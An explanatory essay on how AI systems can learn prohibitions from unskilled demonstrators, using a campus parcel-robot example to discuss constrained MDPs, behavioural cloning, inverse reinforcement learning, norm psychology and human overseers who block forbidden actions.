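# Learning prohibitions from people who cannot demonstrate expert performance

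## Tasks, skill and prohibitions: the basic terms

Imitation learning teaches a robot, or another AI system, by example. A person performs a task, sensors record what the person does, and an algorithm adjusts the system until its behaviour resembles the recording. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes systems that learned in this way to drive a car and to fly a model helicopter through aerobatics. This literature usually calls the teacher an "expert", and most of the methods assume that the teacher is skilled at the task. Yet people without that skill can still know what the task prohibits. Someone who has never driven, for example, knows that a car must not mount the pavement. A system that could learn such prohibitions from non-experts would have far more potential teachers, provided that it did not also learn to imitate their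 unskilled performance.

Suppose a university wants a robot to carry parcels from the main gate to the library. The paved path takes 12 minutes. Cutting across the lawn takes 10, but the university forbids it. The robot's designers record several people walking the route. One of them, who is new to the campus, takes a wrong turn, stops to read a map and arrives after 20 minutes, but she never steps on the grass.

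The newcomer is a *demonstrator*, a person whose behaviour in a task a system can learn from, and the robot is the *learner*. Her *task skill* is low, where task skill means how well she achieves the task's goal, regardless of whether she follows its rules. She respects the *prohibition*, the rule that some action or outcome must not occur, whatever the benefit. A student who walks across the lawn in 10 minutes shows high task skill but commits a *violation*. A visitor who gives up and goes home produces a *failure* but no violation.

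### The campus as a mathematical model

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here mostly the robot's position. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as rolling one square north. A *reward* is a number that scores each step. If every minute on the way earns −1, the path scores −12 in total, the lawn −10 and the newcomer's walk −20. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

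In this model the best policy is to cross the lawn. To rule that out, the designers add a *cost*, a second number that they keep apart from the reward. Let the cost be 1 for a crossing of the lawn and 0 for everything else. A *constrained Markov decision process* then asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays at or below a limit d:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

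Here s, a, r and c are the state, action, reward and cost at step t, and 𝔼 is the average over many trips under the policy π. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls the policies that meet every limit the "feasible policy set"; a shorter name is the *safe set*.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish hard constraints, where the limit d is the lowest possible cost (usually zero), from soft constraints, where d is higher. Costs are never negative, so an average cost of zero rules out even rare crossings. With d = 0.1, the robot may cross on one trip in ten, and the best policy does so, which cuts the average trip from 12 minutes to 11.8. Every prohibition, as the term is used here, is a hard constraint, but some hard constraints instead represent something physically impossible,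 such as passing through the library wall.

Subtracting from the reward for stepping on the grass may not keep a robot off it when conditions change. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of routes much like these. If the penalty is equivalent to 3 minutes, crossing the lawn counts as 13 minutes, so the robot takes the 12-minute path. If roadworks then lengthen the path to 15 minutes, a robot that learned the penalty crosses the lawn, while one that learned the constraint still goes round. A penalty of a thousand minutes would keep the robot off the grass in both cases, but the designers would then be using a large number to imitate a constraint. A learner that infers the penalty from behaviour also has no reason to arrive at such a large number, because any penalty above 2 minutes explains why people on the original campus keep to the path.

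### Copying the actions

The most direct method of imitation is *behavioural cloning*. It treats the recording as a list of states with the action that the demonstrator took in each, and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. For policies that output probabilities, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the usual objective: minimise the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. Over N recorded steps this is

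$$\min_{\pi}\ -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

The loss is large when the policy gives a low probability to what the demonstrator did. Suppose the newcomer makes the trip ten times and turns the wrong way at the fountain on seven of them. The policy that minimises the loss turns the wrong way there with probability 0.7. She never steps onto the grass at the edge of the lawn, so the policy gives that step a probability of zero.

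So cloning does pass on her avoidance of the lawn, but only as another habit, like the wrong turning. The habit is fragile because, as Osa and colleagues point out, a learner often ends up in states that the demonstrator never visited. If the robot's wheel slips onto the grass, the recording contains no example of how to get off, since the newcomer was never on it. Osa and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which a person walks round an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss, and the robot learns to make the detour even when nothing is there.

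Recent experiments measured how much of its demonstrators' low skill a cloned policy picks up. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, trained policies on recordings of two experienced and two inexperienced people steering a simulated robot arm by remote control. In one task, the arm has to place a square nut on a rod. With 100 demonstrations from each pair, the policies trained on the inexperienced pair succeeded within 25 seconds on 35% of attempts, compared with 55% for the policies trained on the experienced pair. With 100 seconds allowed, the rates were 52% and 57%. Most of the gap was therefore due to slowness, which the policies had copied from the operators. Among attempts that succeeded with a single grasp, the inexperienced pair took 1.74 times as long from grasp to placement as the experienced pair, and the policies trained on them took 1.95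 times as long as the other policies.

Slowness did not explain the whole gap. In a second task, moving a can between bins, extra time closed much less of it. Mixing in good demonstrations did not help either. On the nut task, with 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, an even mixture from the two groups gave a success rate of 47%, compared with 52% from the inexperienced pair alone. Each group had only two people, so these figures reflect the four particular operators more than inexperience in general. But the direction of the results is what one would expect from the loss function.

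Discarding the poor demonstrations can work badly. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that novice operators often hesitate or pause where experienced ones do not. When they trained a cup-stacking robot only on the shortest quarter of their recordings, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials. Their own method keeps the path of each demonstration but replaces its timing with a pace learned from faster people, and a robot trained this way succeeded in 29 of 30. On the campus, this method would remove the newcomer's pause over the map but keep her path, including both her wrong turns and her avoidance of the lawn.

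### Inferring the reward

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error when the reward is known. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations, then computes a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. It is based on the idea that a person's goal may be better than her execution of it. If the robot could infer that the newcomer wanted to reach the library quickly without touching the grass, it could get there in 12 minutes while staying off the grass.

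The difficulty lies in the word "explain". Osa and colleagues note that the method recovers the reward by assuming the demonstrations are at least approximately optimal for it. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, called this a critical flaw, because searching for rewards that make a poor demonstrator look near-optimal leads to poor behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe how this happens with maximum likelihood, a common statistical method that chooses whatever makes the data most probable. It tends to assign high reward to places the demonstrator visits often, whether or not a good policy would visit them. If the newcomer passes the fountain three times on a bad day, a reward for being near the fountain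 fits this behaviour well, and a robot that maximises that reward will circle the fountain.

Many rewards are also consistent with the same walk. Brown and colleagues give the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal.

Kim and colleagues propose to drop the assumption of optimality and to declare, for each demonstrator, an upper bound on how far she falls short. Every reward under which her behaviour is within that bound stays in play, and each further demonstrator can narrow the set. The campus shows both the appeal and the price. Declare that the newcomer is at most 8 minutes worse than the best permitted route. If only minutes counted, the best route would be the lawn, her walk would be 10 minutes worse, and the bound would exclude that reward. A reward that makes the lawn cost at least 2 minutes extra survives. Her prohibition has come out of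 the arithmetic, but only because somebody knew her skill almost to the minute: with a declared bound of 10, the reward without any objection to the lawn survives too. (A related family of methods, *constraint inference*, takes the reward as known and works out the unknown constraints from how demonstrators behave.)

### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

The more common way to allow for poor performance is to build error into the model of the person. The standard choice is the Boltzmann model, or noisy rationality: people choose better options more often, but not always. For two options A and B, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives the probability of choosing A as a logistic function of the difference in reward:

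$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,(r_A-r_B)\big)}$$

The *rationality parameter* β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. With more than two options, the probability that she picks a given option is proportional to exp(β × the option's value).

Put in the newcomer's two routes, the 12-minute path and the 20-minute ramble, and assume that she cares only about time. With β = 0.1 the model gives her a 31% chance of taking the ramble. With β = 1 the chance is about one in 3,000. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 and then receives a recording of the ramble will therefore favour almost any other account of what she wants, the love of fountains included. At β = 0.1 the ramble is unremarkable and calls for no such account. (The values have meaning only relative to the unit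 of reward. Count in seconds and the same person needs a β sixty times smaller.)

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when the assumed value of β is wrong. Much earlier work had left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. They proved that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In their simulations, overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it, so they advise choosing a low value when there is no good estimate. They also ran a small study in which seven people steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls. For these demonstrations, estimating β from tasks with a known reward gave better results than using the default. The same people chose almost perfectly when they only had to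 say which of two routes was better, so β depends on the activity as well as the person.

The model treats the newcomer's errors as noise, but she turns wrong at the fountain because she believes the library is that way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the related point that Boltzmann rationality captures only an inability to optimise, not learning or exploration. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but did no better than the default for simulated people who misjudged how likely good outcomes were. Human observers seem to reason about beliefs without prompting. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), subjects explained why someone had walked a certain way to a place to eat, and their explanations included that the walker did not know one shop was open or wrongly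 believed another was.

A low β accounts for the newcomer's wandering, but only by treating all her choices as weak evidence of what she wants, including her choice to stay off the grass.

### The same problem in text

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from human examples in much the same way. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. After "so long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the system draws a word according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training on a large body of text adjusts the model to lower the average negative log probability of each token that came next. Instruction tuning then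 continues this training on requests paired with suitable responses. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) explains that this is behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. A model that trains on careful but clumsy answers will therefore learn both the care and the clumsiness. The ordinary loss has no term for text to avoid. One way to add one is the *unlikelihood loss*, a penalty that grows with the probability the model gives to a forbidden output.

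### Keeping the rule, dropping the wandering

The recording of the newcomer's walk is a single list of positions and times. She stayed off the lawn because she knew the rule and off parts of the quick path because she never found them, but the list doesn't show which places she avoided on purpose. The robot needs a way to learn to avoid the lawn without also copying the eight minutes she wasted.

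## Why people may know the limits of a task they cannot do

The newcomer knew about the lawn before she knew the way to the library. Perhaps she had read a sign, or perhaps she had learned years earlier that people keep off tended grass. Either way, her knowledge of the rule owed nothing to her skill at crossing the campus. If cases like hers are common, people can teach a learner the limits of many tasks that they perform badly. The argument that they are common has four premises:

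1. Recognising a violation takes less skill than choosing the best action.
2. Many prohibitions apply across many tasks, so people learn them outside the task in question.
3. A prohibition leaves most behaviour open, so it does not fix how well someone does the task.
4. The learner can get its skill from another source.

Each premise fails for some prohibitions. The failures matter, because a robot surgeon needs reliable limits far more than a parcel robot does.

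### What to do and what not to do

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 for treating "what to do" and "what not to do" as separate problems. He expected ordinary AI research to keep making systems better at the first, but thought progress was needed on the second because catastrophe happens when a capable system does not know what not to do. He also thought the second problem might be easier. People struggle to say what their values are, but children learn not to litter and not to take other people's things. A system that followed such norms might not share human values in any deep sense, but people would still be in charge and could go on building better systems.

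A reader replied that Shah's idea of a norm combined three features. Most norms forbid something, though some require action, such as helping an injured person. Norms are also incomplete, because they rule out some behaviour without singling out one best policy. Finally, they belong to groups. Which side of the road a country drives on hardly matters, as long as visitors drive on the same side as everyone else. Shah agreed that researchers could study the features separately, but he expected more from work that tackled all three at once. Separating them helps when learning from unskilled people. A learner can learn a norm without copying the demonstrator's poor performance because norms are incomplete, and someone who has never tried a task can know its rules because the group shares them.

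Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had reached a similar view in 2018 from the economics of contracts. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It explains that a complete contract would align an agent's behaviour with the objectives of its principal (whoever sets the task) in every possible state of the world. The equivalent for a machine is a reward function that is right for every input and output, and nobody can write one. Contracts between people have gaps too. In Shah's example, a client never mentions vases but still expects the cleaner not to break them on purpose.

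Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pointed out that culture and law supply the missing terms. They thought it impossible to write a community's norms into an AI system one by one. They wanted systems that could read and predict the community's reactions, and considered this ability necessary for aligning AI with human values. Shah claimed that following norms may be sufficient to avoid catastrophe. Neither claim requires the person who supplies the missing term to be good at cleaning.

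### Recognising a violation is easier than choosing the best action

In the notation of the Markov decision process, someone who wants to act well in state s has to find

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a} Q(s,a)$$

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a and then continuing as well as possible. That means comparing all the options and looking ahead to the end of the trip. Someone checking for a violation only has to ask whether c(s, a) is above zero for the one action in front of her. On the campus, she looks to see whether there is grass under the wheels.

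*Learning Normativity*, a research agenda for AI alignment, describes the same gap in language. People recognise correct usage better than they produce it, and they can often correct their own slips, even though they cannot fully state the rules of grammar. The essay also warns against treating any one kind of evidence as a gold standard, because ordinary writing contains mistakes, people sometimes mislabel examples, and the rules they can state have exceptions. On this view, when a person says "that's wrong", the learner should treat it as good evidence of a violation but be able to conclude later that the person was mistaken.

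Psychologists have measured how fast people notice breaches of everyday norms. Salvador, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Genes, culture, and neural sensitivity to norm violations*, showed students in Michigan and Tokyo a place followed by a behaviour, such as singing in a hospital, and asked how strongly the behaviour violated the norms there. In the 375 people with usable recordings, violations drew a stronger brain response than normal behaviour about 0.43 seconds after the behaviour appeared. This response also occurs when a word does not fit its context, and it was no larger for strong violations than for weak ones, so it may reflect surprise more than disapproval. The brain does seem to process moral violations somewhat differently, because *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that one brain response came earlier for moral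 violations than for violations of meaning.

People may notice a moral violation without paying attention to it. In *Automatic detection of moral information* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 20 students watched a small cross for changes while pictures appeared behind it. An immoral picture in a run of moral ones produced an early brain response, but a moral picture in a run of immoral ones did not. The response was about as strong when the students ignored the pictures as when they had to look at them for another purpose. However, all the pictures concerned harm or care, so the result may not extend to rules whose violation does no visible harm.

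Brain responses are also an imperfect guide to what people can judge. In *Influence of perceived social support on detection of social norm violation*, participants accurately distinguished norm violations from acceptable behaviour whether or not they felt well supported. Only those who felt less supported showed a stronger brain response to the violations.

In *Teaching Robots "Manners"*, DARPA (2017), which funds research for the US military, announced the results of a project on human norms, and one of its managers remarked that people detect norm violations very quickly. Bertram Malle, who led the project, later ran experiments that complicate this remark. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed 119 people pictures of places such as a library and a beach, and gave them a minute per picture to type what one should, may or may not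 do there. Those listing what one may not do typed 4.95 answers on average, compared with 6.37 for those listing what one should do, and they agreed with one another less. In a follow-up, the researchers asked what was "forbidden" instead of "not allowed", in case the word "not" had slowed people down, and found the same differences.

In a second experiment, 322 people saw a scene and answered yes or no to one action after another: is this forbidden here, or, in another group, should one do this here? They needed about 1.5 seconds to confirm a prohibition typical of the scene and 1.1 seconds to confirm a typical prescription. Malle and colleagues also calculated how well people told the rules of one scene from the rules of another, using a standard measure from signal detection theory:

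$$d' = z(H)-z(F)$$

The measure d′ equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of "yes" answers to rules that earlier participants had listed for this scene, F is the share for rules listed for other scenes, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means people cannot tell the scene's own rules from those of other scenes. The average d′ was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions. Under the usual assumptions, someone who had to pick the scene's own rule from a pair would be right about 85% of the time with prescriptions and 64% with prohibitions.

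Malle and colleagues may overstate their findings when they conclude that people have real difficulty discriminating between prohibitions. Their measure counts a "yes" to another scene's rule as an error, but some rules apply in both scenes. A ban on stealing, for example, holds in a restaurant as well as in a library. It is harder to dismiss the finding that people recognised a scene's own prohibitions less often (83%) than its own prescriptions (95%).

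They suggest that people in a place think of what they should do there, but think of a prohibition only when they consider the forbidden act. People arriving at a beach, for example, don't need to remember that murder is forbidden. If so, designers will learn more by showing people possible actions and asking which are wrong than by asking them to list rules, and designers should not assume that anything missing from a list is allowed.

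None of these experiments tests whether people are better at recognizing violations than at avoiding them, because keeping quiet in a library is about as easy as noticing when someone else is noisy. Testing this would require a task that most people cannot do.

A patient knows that her surgeon must not operate on the wrong knee or leave a sponge inside her, but she could not tell from a video that a clamp was about to damage a nerve. An airline passenger would object to a pilot who smelled of alcohol, but would not notice that the plane had descended below its safe height in cloud. He would also raise false alarms, because breaking off a landing and climbing steeply can feel like an emergency even though it is often the safest choice. The problem is worse in cryptography. Any layperson knows that a stranger must not be able to read an encrypted message, but he could watch a program reuse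 a number meant to be used only once, which exposes the contents in many encryption schemes, and see nothing wrong.

In all these cases, whether an action is forbidden depends on what it will lead to. The cost function then looks more like this:

$$c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(\text{harm}\mid s,a)>\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here ε is the highest risk that people will accept. Working out the cost of an action requires predicting its consequences, which is much of what makes someone good at the task. A layperson still knows which outcome is forbidden, but may recognise it only once it has happened, unless the harm is locally avoidable. Harm is locally avoidable if someone can still prevent it by blocking one last recognisable action.

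AI systems now produce a great deal of work that their users could not have produced themselves, so whether lay people can judge that work is a practical question. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) says that crowd workers do well at simple image labelling but cannot reliably tell whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound or whether health advice is clinically appropriate.

A small experiment in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) tells us little about whether non-experts can spot violations in expert work. Two experts and two non-experts rated each of 21 AI analyses of lung cancer data. An AI system had produced nine of them unaided and twelve with additional task-specific skills. Experts rated the quality of the skill-assisted analyses higher on average (5.50 compared with 5.11), as did non-experts (4.72 compared with 4.47). Non-experts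 also saw less risk of faulty methods or interpretation in the skill-assisted analyses. But with so few analyses, all three differences could be due to chance. Even a reliable match between the averages would not show that experts and non-experts objected to the same analyses, and a rating of quality is not a judgement that someone has broken a rule.

Sometimes expertise does not help people recognise a violation either. Suppose a university forbids students to hand in text written by AI. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of attempts to tell AI-made from human work, includes a test in which university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, not much better than guessing. In another test, psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from expert advice on readers' mental health questions. The university's rule is about how the text was produced,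 and the text itself may show no trace of that. A flatmate who saw the student paste in an AI-written essay would know the student had broken the rule, even if she could not follow the argument. *Learning Normativity* covers such cases by asking for feedback on the process that leads to an answer as well as on the answer.

### People learn prohibitions outside the task

The same scene experiments support the idea that prohibitions carry over from one activity to another. Malle and colleagues took the ten rules that people named most often for each of eight scenes, and found that 87.5% of the prescriptions appeared in only one scene, compared with 48.8% of the prohibitions. So about half of the prohibitions were also named for a quite different scene, where someone could have learned them.

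But the other half was specific to one scene, even with only eight scenes to compare. A trade with its own equipment and dangers probably has many more prohibitions that outsiders never encounter. Some norms also apply only to certain people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* contrasts a rule against causing unnecessary harm, which applies to everyone, with the expectations placed on leaders.

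Roles create exceptions to general rules as well as extra duties. Almost everyone learns not to cut other people with knives, but a learner that applied this rule in an operating theatre would forbid surgery. A passenger might want to ban switching off an engine in flight, but a pilot may have to do so if it catches fire. Outsiders can therefore make a learner too strict as well as too lax, so someone who knows the task has to supply the exceptions.

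Still, people who do not perform a task may know rules that cannot be learned from the task itself. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) imagine an AI system learning to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers and use only dark ones, though neither practice seems to make an arrow work better. One man uses brightly coloured feathers and makes his arrows about 2.3 metres long, instead of the usual 1.4 to 1.7. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

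Among the Awá, bright feathers belong on the headbands and bracelets that men wear in religious rituals. An Awá who had never made an arrow could presumably know this, while a champion archer from another country would not.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call these "silly rules", rules whose violation has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. They stress that such rules can matter deeply to the people who follow them. Their simulations suggest a reason why groups have so many. Each time such a rule applies, members can see whether others are still willing to enforce rules in general. When the simulated members became wrongly pessimistic about this, groups with many silly rules that were easy to uphold kept more of their population than groups with few. When the rules were burdensome to uphold, the groups with the most of them collapsed quickly. If real communities work at all like this,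 they will have many prohibitions that a learner cannot deduce from what makes a task succeed.

### A prohibition leaves most behaviour open

The safe set on the campus contains the 12-minute walk, the newcomer's 20-minute walk and the route of the visitor who gave up and went home. A robot that learns this set does not learn which of them is best. That is an advantage here, because the robot does not learn to be as slow as the newcomer.

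Prohibitions are also hard to learn by observation. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, point out that when people comply with a prohibition, there is usually no behaviour to see. Disapproval, such as scolding someone for jumping a queue, reveals much more. But it is rarer in communities where people keep the rules, which are the communities where one would most want to train a robot.

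A duty to rescue a drowning child is different because it rules out nearly everything else a bystander might do. A non-swimmer can know the duty and still demonstrate it badly. Rewording the command as a prohibition, "do not let the child drown", does not help, because the safe set then contains only successful rescues. But almost anyone can carry out a duty to call the emergency services. Whether an unskilled person can follow a rule therefore matters more than whether the rule is positive or negative.

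Cryptography also fails this test, because most of the task is meeting the limit that no eavesdropper may learn the contents of a message. Someone who cannot design a secure protocol therefore cannot demonstrate safe behaviour.

On the campus, stopping is always an easy way to comply. Many dangerous tasks have no such option. A surgeon who stops halfway leaves the patient open on the table, and an airliner cannot stop in mid-air. Even a parcel robot can do harm by standing still, for instance in a doorway people need to use.

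People also call many things forbidden that they would allow in an emergency. A robot that must never enter a home uninvited will stay outside even when someone inside needs help in a fire. Malle, Bello and Scheutz place norms on a scale where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed, and ordinary English has gradations such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden". When norms conflict, they would have the robot break the less important one. This suits everyday rules, but a prohibition that holds whatever the benefit cannot be traded off in this way. A learner that turned every expression of mild disapproval into a hard constraint could end up with an empty safe set, because every available action, including doing nothing, would be a violation.

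### The skill can come from another source

Shah's division of labour assumes that ordinary progress in AI will produce the skill anyway. *Learning Normativity* adds that a learner need not stop at the level of its teachers. People sometimes surpass their teachers, and they could recognise writing with fewer mistakes and better arguments than their own. The Awá case shows why such a learner would still need people, since a system that taught itself to make arrows by testing which ones fly well would not learn from those tests to avoid bright feathers.

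Outside skill also helps the surgical patient. She can say that the operation must not leave her unable to walk, and a model with medical knowledge can estimate which actions carry that risk. In the formula above, she chooses the harm and has a say in ε, and the model supplies the probability, so the constraint requires both. The protection depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions, which the patient cannot check, and a skilled system may find a permitted way to cause the same harm.

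### Which prohibitions non-experts can teach

The case for learning prohibitions from unskilled people is strongest when they can see the violation in the act itself, know the rule from ordinary life, and need no special ability to follow it. Rules against walking on the lawn, entering a private room, or opening someone else's parcel meet all three conditions. Experiments on everyday norms suggest that people readily recognise such violations, although they may not think to mention the rule until someone shows them the act.

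Non-experts can name outcomes that must not happen, such as a crash or a leaked message, but someone or something else has to work out which actions would cause them. Other prohibitions are known only to specialists, or only a specialist can see when they are violated. To teach these, a person has to understand the task but need not perform it well. For example, a retired surgeon whose hands now shake would demonstrate an operation poorly but could still tell a robot when to stop.

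## Stopping a forbidden action without knowing the best one

Someone who cannot show a robot how to do a task may still be able to tell it when to stop. Suppose the newcomer to the campus watches the parcel robot through its camera and presses a key whenever it is about to roll onto the lawn, which keeps it on the path. In an *intervention* like this, a person replaces a forbidden action with a harmless one without teaching the robot to do the task well. The newcomer still does not know the way to the library, but the robot can find it by trial and error, using travel time as its reward signal. Because she never steers, her wrong turns do not enter the training data. An intervention also marks the specific action that was wrong, which a failed demonstration does not.

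### A filter between the learner and the world

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes this arrangement in a general form. A program sits between the learner (the "agent") and its environment, and the person acts only through this program. The program can change the actions the learner sends to the environment and the states and rewards it gets back. The person doesn't need to know anything about the learner's algorithm, so the same set-up works with any algorithm.

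In one example, a learner moves around a grid where reaching the goal earns 1 point and entering a lava pit loses 200. When the learner tries to step into the lava, the person stops the move. The program reports that the learner is still on the same square and has lost at least 200 points. It also stores the square and the move in a table. After the learner has tried every fatal move once, the program can use the table to block them all, and the person can leave.

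Abel and colleagues also proved that the person's knowledge of the task can be quite poor. Say that her estimate of each action's value, written Q_H(s, a), is wrong by at most e. She blocks an action only if it looks more than 2e worse than the one that looks best to her:

$$Q_H(s,a) < \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2e$$

This rule never blocks the best action, because the person's estimate of its value is at most e too low and her estimate for any other action is at most e too high. It always blocks an action that is actually more than 4e worse than the best. In the lava grid, stepping into a pit is at least 200 points worse than staying out. She could therefore misjudge every move by up to 40 points, forty times the value of the goal, and still block every step into the lava without ever blocking the best move, even though she could not guide anyone to the goal with errors that large.

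She does have to know roughly how wrong she might be. Abel and colleagues used a program in place of the person in their experiments.

### Four and a half hours of blocking

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used real people as overseers. The three Atari video games they used have far too many possible screens to list in a table, so they trained a classifier to block actions instead. They defined a catastrophic action as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, which makes it a violation of a prohibition rather than merely poor play.

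An overseer watched a new learner play a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours. Each time the learner chose a forbidden action, the overseer blocked it, a harmless action replaced it, and the learner received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network on the recorded screens and actions to predict which actions the overseer would block. The network took over the blocking while the learner practised at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

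| Game | Forbidden outcome | What replaced a blocked action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | A move upwards | No violations |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots the barriers that protect it | The same move without firing | No violations |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | Another choice by the learner | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

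Learners without an overseer committed more than ten thousand violations in each game. The blocked learners still reached high scores in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner they died about once in 10,000 frames instead of once in 200. The network for that game missed some situations that looked unlike its training examples. The overseers had also made labeling mistakes. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the network, the death rate fell to a twentieth of its previous level.

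The overseers were two of the authors, who had written the rules and deliberately made the ones for Pong and Space Invaders easy to learn. So the experiment shows that blocking can work when the overseer is attentive and the rule is clear, but it did not compare skilled players with people who had never seen the games.

### Why a large penalty was not enough

Saunders and colleagues also trained learners that received the penalties but could still carry out the forbidden actions. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could earn in an episode, so a violation could never be worthwhile. For the parcel robot, this would be like a penalty of a thousand minutes for stepping on the grass. The learners broke the rule much less often than those without oversight, but they never stopped breaking it completely.

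The cause seems to be catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that keeps training on recent experience loses what it learned from events that no longer happen. A learner that avoids the forbidden zone for long enough loses what it learned about the zone and has to enter it again to relearn it. Even after a learner had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. While learning continued, it attempted about 0.012 violations per episode. The rate fell to 0.003 when the researchers switched learning off, and to zero when they also made the learner always take its top-ranked action.

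Blocking does not depend on what the learner remembers. The classifier trained on one Pong player also stopped every violation by several other players, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### How long a person would have to watch

The overseer has to keep watching until the classifier has enough examples of violations. Saunders and colleagues put the time at

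$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of violations the classifier needs to see, and ρ is the number of observations for each violation. In Pong, the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. But once the Pong player had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from a player that began with those habits would take 110 days.

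Examples of a forbidden action therefore take longer to collect when the learner avoids it. In Space Invaders, the learner responded to early blocks by staying to the left of all the barriers, so the overseer rarely saw it shoot the other two barriers. Waiting for those examples would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen. For Montezuma's Revenge, a large game in which the player can walk off ledges in many rooms, they estimated that the overseer would have to watch for at least a year.

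Robots can now learn some tasks so quickly that a person can watch all of the training. In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in about 20 minutes, with a person stepping in when it went wrong. Training that short doesn't need a classifier to block forbidden actions, because the person can block them. But once the person leaves, only what the robot has retained from training keeps it from taking those actions.

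### When the last moment is too late

Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes, which an overseer can still block at the last moment, and argued that blocking them takes no skill at the game. In Pong, for example, if the paddle is just above the forbidden strip and the learner chooses "down", the overseer sends "up" instead. She does not need to know where the ball is, or even that the aim is to hit it.

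Now suppose the forbidden outcome is losing a point. The ball will reach the paddle's side of the screen in 40 frames, 100 pixels above the paddle, and the paddle moves 2 pixels per frame. The paddle can cover only 80 pixels in that time, so the point is already lost while the ball is still in mid-air. To save the point, the overseer would have had to send the paddle upwards at least 10 frames ago. That requires predicting where the ball will go and knowing how far the paddle can travel, which is most of what it takes to play Pong well. In the real game, according to Saunders and colleagues, the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

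Abel and colleagues give the example of a car that can avoid an obstacle by braking at the last second when it is moving very slowly, but not when it has a lot of momentum, so someone has to recognise the danger earlier. Their proof about poor estimates does not help here. An overseer who mistakes a doomed position for a safe one overestimates its value by the full harm of the disaster. With an error e that large, the rule no longer guarantees that she will block the action that leads to the disaster.

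*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) states the problem formally. An action may draw no intervention itself but lead to states where one is unavoidable. To avoid all interventions, a learner has to avoid such actions as well as the ones that people block.

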